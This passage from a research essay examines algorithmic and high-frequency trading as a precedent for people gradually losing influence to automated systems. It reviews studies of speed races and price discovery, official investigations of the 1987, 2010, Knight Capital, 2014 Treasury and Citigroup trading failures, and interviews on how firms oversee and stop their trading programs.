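These races were hard to measure because ordinary market data record only successful orders. If five firms race for a stale quote, the data show only the winner's trade. An exchange's own message records also include failed attempts, such as buy orders and cancellations that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They looked for moments when several firms tried to trade against or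 cancel the same quotes and some failed. They then worked out what a win was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

Shares in the 100 largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first. Races accounted for 22 percent of trading volume, or 44 percent if one counts messages up to three milliseconds apart. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the trade was losing money one second later.

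The model predicts that such small prizes add up to a charge on investors. In London, that charge was 0.53 basis points on trading outside the races. A pension fund that traded £10,000 of shares would have paid just over £3 for liquidity, including 53 pence to cover losses in races. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimate that batch auctions would make liquidity 17 percent cheaper. They put the sum at stake in share markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year.

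Six firms accounted for 82 percent of race wins and 87 percent of losses, since the same few firms entered nearly every race. In London, the top six did about 80 percent of the taking in races but supplied only 42 percent of the quotes that were taken, so on balance money flowed from slower market makers to faster firms. This differs from the simplest version of the model, in which fast firms post all the quotes and take turns losing. The transfer fits the precedent reading's prediction that the fastest firms capture a gain or spend it on speed. But the amount is small compared with the total cost of trading, and batch auctions could remove it while leaving the trading programs in place.

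### Which prices became more accurate

Cheap trading is of limited use if prices are wrong. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, tested whether fast traders push prices toward lasting values or away from them. They used Nasdaq data that separated high-frequency firms' trades from everyone else's, and a statistical model that divides each price movement into a permanent part and a temporary part. If a share jumps from $50.00 to $50.10 and then settles at $50.06, six cents of the jump are permanent, which economists treat as information, and four cents are a temporary error. The model covered each of the 23,400 seconds in a trading day, according to CFA Institute's *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery (Digest Summary)* (2015).

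On average, even on the most turbulent days, high-frequency firms bought before permanent price rises and sold when a price was temporarily too high. This effect came from orders that accepted another trader's price. When the same firms posted quotes and waited, they tended to lose to traders who knew more. Their trades predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead, so the evidence shows that prices reflect information seconds sooner, which matters to other traders but hardly at all to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

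More recent evidence also shows that prices adjust to news abruptly. In *Warp Speed Price Moves*, Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) studied company earnings announcements, most of which come after the exchanges close, when trading is thin and prices are noisy. Using a test designed for such data, they found that the announcing company's share price almost always jumps, and that shares in other companies and the market as a whole become more likely to jump at the same time.

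A large jump when news arrives also means that the price did not contain the news beforehand. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of the news in earnings reports was already in the price. For example, if a share rises by 10 percent over the month that ends with an earnings report, and 7 points of the rise come before the report, then investors had worked out most of the news in advance. In 54,879 observations, each covering one company in one quarter, an increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading was associated with 9 to 13 percent less information in the price before the report.

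The likely reason is that programs make research less profitable. An analyst might spend three weeks visiting a retailer's shops, conclude that sales are up, and start to buy. Programs detect the pattern in the orders and buy too, so the price rises before the analyst's fund has bought all it wants. Next time, the fund may not pay for the visits. This is consistent with the findings of Brogaard and colleagues, because programs can speed up the last few seconds of a price's adjustment and still weaken the incentive to gather information weeks earlier.

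Companies whose shares attract many trading programs may differ from others in ways that also affect how much investors research them, so an experiment is useful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ran one by raising the smallest permitted price step, or tick, for randomly selected shares. Lee and Watts found in *Tick Size Tolls* that algorithmic trading in those shares fell. In the weeks before earnings reports, more people looked up the companies' filings in the regulator's public database. Prices predicted earnings better before the reports and moved less after them. The shares also moved less in step with other shares, a sign that traders were responding to facts about each company.

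A larger tick also changes trading costs and market makers' earnings, so the slowdown in algorithmic trading may not explain the whole effect. But the result agrees with Weller's, and it shows that a regulator could reduce automation without stopping the market. Over the long run, the share prices of large US companies became better predictors of their earnings several years ahead, so any loss from programs discouraging research was too small to reverse that trend.

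This is the most relevant finding in the trading data for treating algorithmic markets as a precedent for gradual disempowerment, because it suggests that programs somewhat weakened people's ability to influence prices by discovering information. But Weller's measure cannot distinguish between information from an analyst who visits shops and information from a program that counts cars in satellite photographs, so it would reflect the loss of either.

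### Price spikes too brief for people

Johnson and colleagues based their claim of an "all-machine phase" at timescales below about one second on a count of sudden crashes and spikes in individual US shares. They counted an event when the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total (40 cents on a $50 share), within 1.5 seconds. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, they found 18,520 such events between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day, and the number rose as durations fell below human reaction time.

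Johnson and colleagues explained the change with a theory about the variety of strategies in the market and the amount of information traders process. Because the ten companies with the most events were large international banks, the researchers suspected a link between the events and the slow breakdown of the financial system around 2008. They rejected the idea that the events were just a by-product of a market rule.

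Critics have accepted that the events happened but disputed that many programs, reacting to one another, caused them. Their main objection is that a single large order can meet the test of ten price moves in a row without anyone else reacting. A large sell order uses up the best offer to buy, then the next best, and so on down the order book, and each match appears in the data as a separate trade at a lower price.

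Braun and colleagues checked how often this happened in the shares of large US companies during 2007 and 2008, and found 5,529 events. In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, one order moved the best price by at least half a percent. In more than 40 percent of all events, one order met the full 0.8 percent criterion by itself. A person could have sent such an order. Shares with gaps in their order books were the most vulnerable. In 2008, Goldman Sachs had 124 events, while Apple, whose order book was densely filled, had 9. The data had time stamps only to the nearest second, which is a serious weakness because these events often last less than a second.

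*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blamed these crashes on a particular US trading rule. The rule protects the best price on each exchange, so a broker normally cannot trade at a worse price on one exchange while another offers a better one. Intermarket sweep orders are an exception. A broker using them sends orders to every exchange with a better quote, and may then trade through many price levels on one exchange without checking whether others have better prices further down their order books. The paper examined 5,140 events from the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011, and classified 68 percent as started by sweep orders. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89 in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as sweep orders.

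Virgilio (2024) considers this causal claim too strong, since other researchers treat sweep orders only as something that can worsen a fall or help predict returns. Traders might also use sweep orders because a price is already collapsing. Still, sweep orders made up 87 percent of the trades in Golub and colleagues' events but, by one estimate they cite, only 32 percent of volume during the flash crash of May 2010.

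Henrichs and colleagues repeated the work of Braun and colleagues with more precise data for 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 492 of the 2021 events happened on one day in January. The spread tended to widen before an event began, and the largest price jumps occurred with small trading volumes. Most events came just after the main trading session opened or just after it closed, when order books hold few orders. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of orders cause most events, regardless of who is trading, and that programs reacting to one another do not appear to be the cause.

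Their comparison across years also casts doubt on an abrupt change of phase. If machines had created a new kind of market, the events should have looked different once machines had taken over almost completely, but the pattern in 2014 and 2021 resembled that of 2007 and 2008. The frequency of events is inconclusive. Using a two-second time limit for both studies, the rate works out at just under six events per share per year in both the earlier period and 2014. But the earlier period included a financial crisis, which should have raised the rate, so finding the same rate in a calmer year is not entirely reassuring.

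All of these studies rely on public records that do not identify traders, so they cannot show who withdrew the orders and left the book thin. On a modern exchange, it was probably a program. Johnson and colleagues' claim that prices can move sharply and recover before any person can respond still stands. But the trading data offer little direct support for their explanation that many programs were prompting one another to trade, an idea researchers later tested in a laboratory.

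### Why an accurate price can still be opaque

Economists have good measures of the cost of trading, how quickly prices reflect news and whether price movements last. A market could do well on all of these measures even if nobody could explain why any price had moved. Comparing a price with later events, such as the next earnings report, can show whether it was accurate, but not whether anyone understands what caused it.

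Suppose the shares of a furniture maker fall from $50 to $48 in half a second, and a month later the company reports poor sales. Judged by the outcome, the lower price was accurate. On the day of the fall, however, an investor could not tell whether a program had found weak demand in card-payment data, a fund had sold shares to pay departing clients, or the fall had spread from a related security. Weak demand is a reason to sell, but a fund's need for cash may be a reason to buy. A manager at the company could act on evidence of weak demand but would learn nothing from the fund's sale.

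The statistical model used by Brogaard and colleagues cannot help this investor, because it classifies any lasting price change as information. If every program made the same mistake and no one corrected it, the resulting price change would also last, and the model would classify it as information too.

People can also explain prices fairly well when those prices are a doubtful guide to what a company is worth, as with American Airlines on 28 January 2021. There were 492 brief price events that day, 444 of them in the airline's shares. Henrichs and colleagues attribute the surge to a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall must buy shares as the price rises, and so push it higher.

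Prices were opaque long before computers, but in Hayek's example of tin, somebody, perhaps a mine manager or a new customer, knew the local fact that moved the price. A journalist or an official could in principle have traced the price back to that person. When a program trades on thousands of weak statistical signals, there may be no such fact for anyone to have known. The price may be just as useful to buyers and sellers, but it is harder to correct or learn from.

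Even complete trading records may not show what caused a price movement. On 15 October 2014, prices in the US Treasury bond market, one of the largest in the world, swung sharply within minutes. Official investigators had data on individual participants' activity in both the bonds and related futures. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, their report concluded that these data "did not reveal a clear, single cause" of the movement and drew attention to how closely human and automated traders depended on one another.

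## Investigations of automated trading failures

Public trading records do not show who traded, but official investigators can obtain records that do. They can also read a firm's internal messages and examine its programs' settings. Their reports on five failures between 1987 and 2022 show what people decided beforehand, what the programs did, and whether anyone could have intervened.

### October 1987

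On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by almost 23 percent. Less than three months later, a presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady reported that portfolio insurance, a method many pension funds used to limit their losses, had played a large part in the crash. A computer model calculated how much a fund should hold in shares at each price level. As prices fell, the model required more sales, which the fund's advisers usually made in share-index futures.

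The Brady report estimated that, after market falls the previous week, the funds needed to make at least $12 billion of sales to follow their models, but had made less than $4 billion by Friday evening. Other traders knew that more sales were coming and tried to sell first. On Monday, one portfolio insurer alone sold about $1.1 billion of shares.

People placed the portfolio insurance sell orders in the 1987 crash and could have ignored the models, so computer speed explains little of the crash. Many funds had decided in advance to sell as prices fell, and each fund's plan depended on somebody else buying. Economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed, partly because share prices also plunged in countries where few funds used it. Exchanges did not cancel the trades, and US share prices took about two years to regain their August 1987 peak.

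### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 a program could carry out a sale of that size in minutes, and other programs did much of the buying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, jointly investigated the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' final report at length and uses records of individual trading accounts to study how the fastest traders behaved.

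In that account, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Budish and colleagues measured the speed race in these same Chicago futures. Prices were already volatile that day, and the order book was thinning.

People at the company chose how much to sell and set an execution algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit and no minimum time. According to the joint report, the company had made a sale of at least that size in the previous 12 months, using a combination of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

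Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means that many investors want to buy. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts at first, but they keep their holdings small and soon began reselling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The joint report compared this to a game of hot potato. Each resale added to the volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling more, although no buyer willing to hold the contracts had appeared.

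A simplified calculation shows how the rule could feed on itself. Suppose that other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The number it sells per minute, S, then settles where

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + m × S), which gives S = 900 / (1 − 0.09 × m)

The program sells about 990 contracts a minute if m is 1 and about 1,640 if m is 5. If m is 12, its sales keep growing until the order is complete. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

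Meanwhile, arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall to the share market. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders in the futures order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the amount at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange, stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Staff had set it to act when a chain of orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still send and cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. The price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. it was close to its level before the plunge. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., and it sold faster while prices were recovering than it had while they were falling.

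The pause is good evidence for the tool reading, because a limit people had set in advance worked when no person could have acted in time. But the pause covered only the futures, and the most extreme trades in many individual shares and exchange-traded funds came after it.

Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically after the large price moves, and staff then had to judge whether it was safe to resume. Each firm could protect itself by switching off its own program, but together the firms removed most of the offers to buy, which made the crash worse for everyone else. There were then almost no buyers for small investors' stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Some shares sold for one cent, against token bids that market makers had posted only to satisfy a duty to quote a price.

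Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel these trades, using a 60 percent threshold chosen after the event. An investor whose shares had sold at a third of their earlier price got them back, but one whose shares had sold at half their earlier price did not.

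### What remains disputed about 2010

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days after the crash. The final report, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to 30 September, gave the fund company's order a central role. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) accepted that this order had shocked the markets but concluded that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day.

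CME objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of that day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume traded while the program was selling. It added that prices had started falling well before the order arrived. But volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb when the same contracts change hands every few seconds. A better measure is how many contracts the buyers were willing to keep, which Kirilenko and colleagues could calculate.

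"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" uses records of every trade in E-mini S&P 500 futures between 3 and 6 May 2010, by more than 15,000 accounts. It uses the first three days to identify accounts that bought and sold all day but held few contracts, and classifies the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. As a group, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. Traders who could offset their futures purchases by selling shares bought most of the excess, at falling prices.

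Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the fast traders had changed their behaviour when prices fell. For each group they estimated the equation

Δy(t) = α + φ × Δy(t−1) + δ × y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ × Δp(t−i)

Here y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δy is the change in that number over one second, and Δp is the change in price. The sum covers the current second and the 20 before it. On the three ordinary days, the coefficient β₀ was positive for high-frequency traders, who tended to buy as the price rose, and negative for market makers, who tended to buy as it fell. The coefficient δ was negative for both groups because both kept moving their holdings back towards zero.

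During the crash, the market makers' trading pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' did not. This weighs against the idea that fast programs suddenly began trading differently, but it does not show that they were harmless. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. The same trading pattern can have a different effect when few other buyers are left. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, because prices and holdings influence each other, and their data leave out orders that never led to a trade. Their paper is also not an independent check on the joint report, which drew partly on an early version of it.

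Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, market makers were losing heavily to better-informed traders. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the futures and the matching New York fund may have broken down. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund company's program only posted offers and waited, so it never forced a price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found, however, that half the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

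In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had used a program that placed large sell orders slightly above the current price, moved them as the price moved, and cancelled them before anyone could accept. This practice, called spoofing, misleads other traders about how much is for sale. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May these orders made up between a fifth and almost a third of all offers to sell in the order book, and that they contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and agreed to pay about $38 million in penalties and forfeited gains. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

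The plea established that Sarao spoofed, but not whether his spoofing caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days without a crash, and by the CFTC's own account he had switched the program off a few minutes before the futures reached their lowest point. The case undermines the official explanation more than it clarifies how much Sarao was to blame. The regulators had detailed trading records in 2010, yet their report left out a trader whom one of them later accused of helping to cause the crash.

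Investigators broadly agree on the order of events but disagree about which ones were necessary for the crash. Prices might have plunged without the fund company's order, or might have held if someone had given the order a price limit, but neither possibility can be tested. Most plausibly, the sale was very large and the traders who were buying could hold only a fraction of it. A person trading by hand could have caused the same problem, though probably not in 20 minutes.

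### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a US broker and market maker that took part in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was caused by a problem on one server. But the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to decisions made over nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, part of the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, but left its code on the servers. In 2005 staff moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 they wrote code to replace Power Peg in time for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began on 1 August, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth, and no written procedure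 required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server and triggered the old code. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after each customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

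People had several chances to prevent or limit this. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program that sent orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so the employees could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen did not display limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

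Technicians then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but they did not understand it and had no instructions on when to disconnect the system. By the test set out earlier, this counts against the tool reading. The remedies that the SEC identified support that reading. A second technician could have found the missed server, and an automatic comparison of orders entering and leaving the program could have exposed the fault. Both were cheap, so Knight could almost certainly have afforded them despite competition.

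The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Knight bore the loss on the rest, needed new investors within days to survive, and merged with the trading firm Getco in 2013. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

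### The US Treasury market, 15 October 2014

Treasury bond prices swung on October 15, 2014, without any known malfunction. At 8:30 a.m., a slightly disappointing report on US retail sales pushed bond yields down. (A bond's yield is the return it offers at its current price, so it falls when the price rises.) About an hour later, with no apparent news, prices shot up and came back down within 12 minutes, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and other staff of the agencies that investigated. Over the day, the yield on ten-year bonds moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level, as the law firm Proskauer noted.

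People had set up the programs that did much of the trading, but no single order or instruction stands out as the start of the movement, and no one person or firm had the power to end it. The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies reported that specialist trading firms using fast programs kept quoting throughout but offered to trade smaller amounts. Banks that dealt in the bonds widened their spreads and at times offered very little. As in 2010, each firm could limit its own risk, but doing so left less liquidity for others.

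The agencies took nine months to report. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the developments they thought had contributed. Investors had changed their positions and their views of global risk, the order book had thinned, and the flow of orders and the supply of liquidity had changed. These developments explain why a given order would have moved the price further than usual, but not why so many buy orders arrived at 9:33 a.m. or why prices turned around six minutes later.

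Of the five cases, this one best supports the precedent reading's claim that people may understand individual programs but not the market they form. The support is limited because the agencies grouped accounts by type of organisation, which can show that trading firms bought more than banks did but not what each program was responding to. An inquiry that examined the programs' instructions as closely as the SEC examined Knight's might have found more, though it would have had to cover many firms at once.

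### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

The failure at Citigroup's London securities firm began with a trader's mistake, according to an almost minute-by-minute reconstruction by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. On the morning of a British public holiday, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

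The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the error. One field on the screen normally showed the order's total value, but the index price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that permitted it, and chose to override. One warning was about the size of the whole order, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. A last window showed that the remaining order was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

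The programs stopped much more of the order than the people did:

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading program | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
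| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm worked as Citigroup intended, spreading the sales over the day, so the firm sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm. That was still $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount. An index of large European companies outside Britain fell to about 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

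The team that usually watched such orders was on scheduled leave, and another desk was covering. Within six seconds, the system sent it 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff did not escalate the alerts, but telephoned other desks and searched the newswires to learn why European markets were falling, without realising that their own firm was selling. A second monitoring team received only eight of the alerts because its system filtered out the rest. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31 a.m., 20 minutes after the sale had ended, and followed up four hours later when no reply came.

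At 9:07 a.m. the trader checked a separate risk screen, expecting to see that the firm stood to gain from a rise in share prices. The screen instead showed a large and growing bet on a fall. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the sell order at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after placing it.

Citigroup's monitoring that morning was close to what *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* calls nominal oversight. The trader had full authority to cancel at every window, but a list of 711 warnings with a single button to dismiss them did not help the trader judge the order. The FCA thought the most important missing control was a firm limit on the value of a whole basket of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Citigroup did so within two weeks, setting the limit at $4 billion.

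The error cost Citigroup $48 million in trading losses. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup settled with the FCA early, which reduced that fine by 30 percent.

### How much the official explanations settle

| Event | Time until the main official report | What it established |
|---|---|---|
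| October 1987 | Under 3 months | A contribution from portfolio insurance, its size still disputed |
| 6 May 2010 | Nearly 5 months | A detailed sequence, with causes still disputed |
| Knight Capital | Over 14 months | A missed server, old code and missing controls |
| Treasury market | 9 months | Contributing conditions, but no single cause |
| Citigroup | Over 24 months | An entry in the wrong box and missing limits |

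The two best-understood failures had the longest delays. Both ended in enforcement cases, which take time even when the facts are clear. Citigroup's trader found the error in minutes, and the firm changed its first limit three days later. The cases differ in whether one firm or a whole market failed. Investigators can trace one firm's mistake to a line of code or a box on a screen, but they have not reached the same certainty about any of the three market-wide events.

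The precedent reading predicts this difference, but so does the simpler account that market crashes are hard to explain even without fast programs. Economists still argue about what caused the crash of October 1987, when people on trading floors handled most orders. Crashes are perhaps hard to explain because thousands of traders respond to one another and any of several conditions might have been enough to cause one. Automation has made crashes shorter and the records much more detailed, but it is unclear whether it has made crashes harder or easier to explain overall.

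No regulator appears to have officially traced a market disruption of 2025 or 2026 to automated or AI trading. One candidate is the jump in US share prices on 7 April 2025, which came within minutes of a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Prices fell back when the White House denied the report. Programs that trade on headlines may have amplified the jump, but people were also desperate for such news that day, and no official finding establishes how much each contributed. The lack of findings is weak evidence that AI trading has been safe, because if inquiries take as long as they did for Knight and Citigroup, a report on an event of late 2026 would not appear until 2028.

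### What accident reports leave out

Regulators investigate failures that cost a great deal or frighten the public, but they seldom publish anything about the orders that limits blocked. Nobody outside Citigroup knows, for example, how often the New York desk's limit had blocked a mistaken order since 2013. Without such figures, it is impossible to say whether controls on trading programs usually work, and a record made up only of accidents makes them look worse than they are.

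Warnings can stay hidden unless a larger failure is investigated. In October 2011, Knight accidentally used test data to quote prices when trading opened on a Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. The details are public because Knight had a larger failure ten months later, and the SEC's investigation of it also covered the earlier one. Knight had responded to the first loss by fixing that one system and adding an item to a checklist, without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Other firms may have had similar warnings and learned more from them, but they would have had no reason to publish them.

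The purpose of an inquiry also affects its findings. To penalise Knight, the SEC had to show that the firm's controls broke a rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Investigators in such an enforcement case will nearly always conclude that identifiable people should have set better limits, which is also the conclusion of the tool reading. They have no reason to ask whether the whole market has become too fast or too complicated. The joint reports on 2010 and 2014 had a wider remit and reached less definite conclusions.

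A sudden crash is weak evidence about a gradual loss of influence, which could happen over years of orderly trading without giving anyone a reason to investigate. In all five cases, people could still change the programs and the rules afterwards, and did.

One detail of the Citigroup case does show control weakening slowly. The bank's trading program suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised that limit from 5 to 15 percent because the COVID-19 pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. The volatility passed, but nobody reviewed the limit for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that the old limit would have suspended more. Citigroup restored the 5 percent limit four days later.

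## Interviews and surveys: what people in trading firms decide and understand

Accident reports describe trading firms when something has gone wrong. Sociologists have interviewed staff and visited their offices to learn what they do on ordinary days. Regulators have sent firms questionnaires about their use of AI. Both kinds of evidence depend on what firms are willing to tell outsiders.

### Who does what in a trading firm

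The sociologist Donald MacKenzie based *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), a history of high-frequency trading, on interviews with traders, exchange staff and people who supply trading firms with technology. A project at Copenhagen Business School looked more closely at how firms manage their trading programs. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reports that the project's researchers held 189 interviews at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020. Most interviewees worked at specialist trading firms, banks or hedge funds in Chicago, New York, London or Amsterdam, and a typical interview lasted about an hour.

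Most trading programs at that time still followed instructions that people had written. A trader would have an idea, such as buying whenever buy orders pile up quickly in the order book, and a developer would turn it into code. Staff would run the program on past market data, then let it trade small amounts, which they gradually increased. Once the program was trading, staff watched its positions and losses. Firms also had a "kill switch" that cancelled all their outstanding orders at once, and Min and Borch describe pressing it as routine when losses became excessive.

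In a firm like this, people choose the goal, the strategy and the limits, and they can stop the program. That is close to the tool reading. With machine learning, the software works out the strategy from data instead.

### A firm whose software devises the strategies

Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff, trades its own money, mainly in futures at CME in Chicago. Since 2014 it has traded only with machine learning. Its managers let Min and Borch conduct 23 interviews with 18 people, make three visits of a couple of days each, and see 324 pages of internal documents, including reports on past incidents. Such access is rare in this secretive industry.

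The managers had chosen to hand strategy to the software, but staff still made many decisions about its training and limits. They checked the data the system learned from, since bad data could distort its later trades. They also had procedures to prevent it from manipulating the market, and blocked it from taking certain actions.

In February 2017, staff used their power to stop the trading system after a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables linking the firm to it. The system ran on a computer beside the exchange's own, near Chicago, so it could keep trading, but staff in London could no longer follow its orders closely. An automatic alert told them about the fault. The head of trading led the response, switching on a slower monitoring tool supplied by CME and working with engineers to find the cause and judge the risk. He decided that the slower tool was not good enough and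 pressed the kill switch. The connection returned about twelve hours later, and staff checked the system and every order before reviewing their response.

The firm stopped a program that was working normally, forgoing any profit it might have made, because people could not watch it properly. This counts in favor of the tool reading. But staff took almost 30 minutes to press the switch. Min and Borch think staff would have acted much faster if the trading itself had gone wrong. For comparison, Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute in its 2012 failure, so half an hour at that rate would have cost more than $300 million. A firm therefore needs automatic limits for problems that move too fast for a person with a switch to stop.

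In 2018 Tyler Capital hired a US law firm to run a mock disaster. In the scenario, the trading system's strategies combined to build up huge positions and set off a market panic while Tyler Capital's monitoring was faulty. Lawyers then questioned staff as a regulator would. Engineers had to loosen some of the controls to make the scenario possible. The law firm judged the normal protections "extremely strong", but Tyler Capital still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

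Tyler Capital was probably among the most careful firms in the business. It let the researchers name it, and they suspect that its managers wanted to set a standard for the industry. The researchers compared what staff at different levels told them with the documents, and concluded that the firm's commitment to safety was real. But the cable incident happened nine months before their first interview at the firm, so they had to reconstruct it from the firm's records and staff's memories. A firm that ignored its alerts, as Knight did, would have had little reason to invite sociologists in.

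### What developers cannot explain

Developers have more trouble explaining a strategy that software learned than one that a colleague wrote. In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, Borch compared the two using 213 interviews and found that, with some kinds of machine learning, people lacked insight into how and why the system produced its trading rules.

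Suppose a program buys when buy orders pile up, and loses money because someone filled the order book with fake ones, as Navinder Sarao did on the selling side. If a person wrote the rule, a developer can read it, see the weakness and add a condition. A neural network may have learned a similar pattern, but the pattern is spread across many numerical weights and mixed with many others. The developer can rerun the day's data without the fake orders to see whether the network's prediction changes, which may identify the cause of this loss. But there is no line of code to correct, and the developer cannot be sure which other tricks would fool the network.

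The loss of insight also affects the firm's owners. They could once ask a trader why a strategy should make money, and judge whether the answer still held when the market changed. Now there may be nobody at the firm who can answer. Borch argues that this worsens the problem of supervising an agent who knows more than the principal, and also changes its nature. Borch also argues that the risks from missing knowledge change most when market conditions shift dramatically.

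Some firms accept this because they can control a program in ways that don't require an explanation. They can test it on past data, start with small trades, cap its positions and switch it off when it loses too much. Human traders also often acted on hunches they could not put into words. Testing on past data is the weak point because it is least informative about market conditions that have not occurred before.

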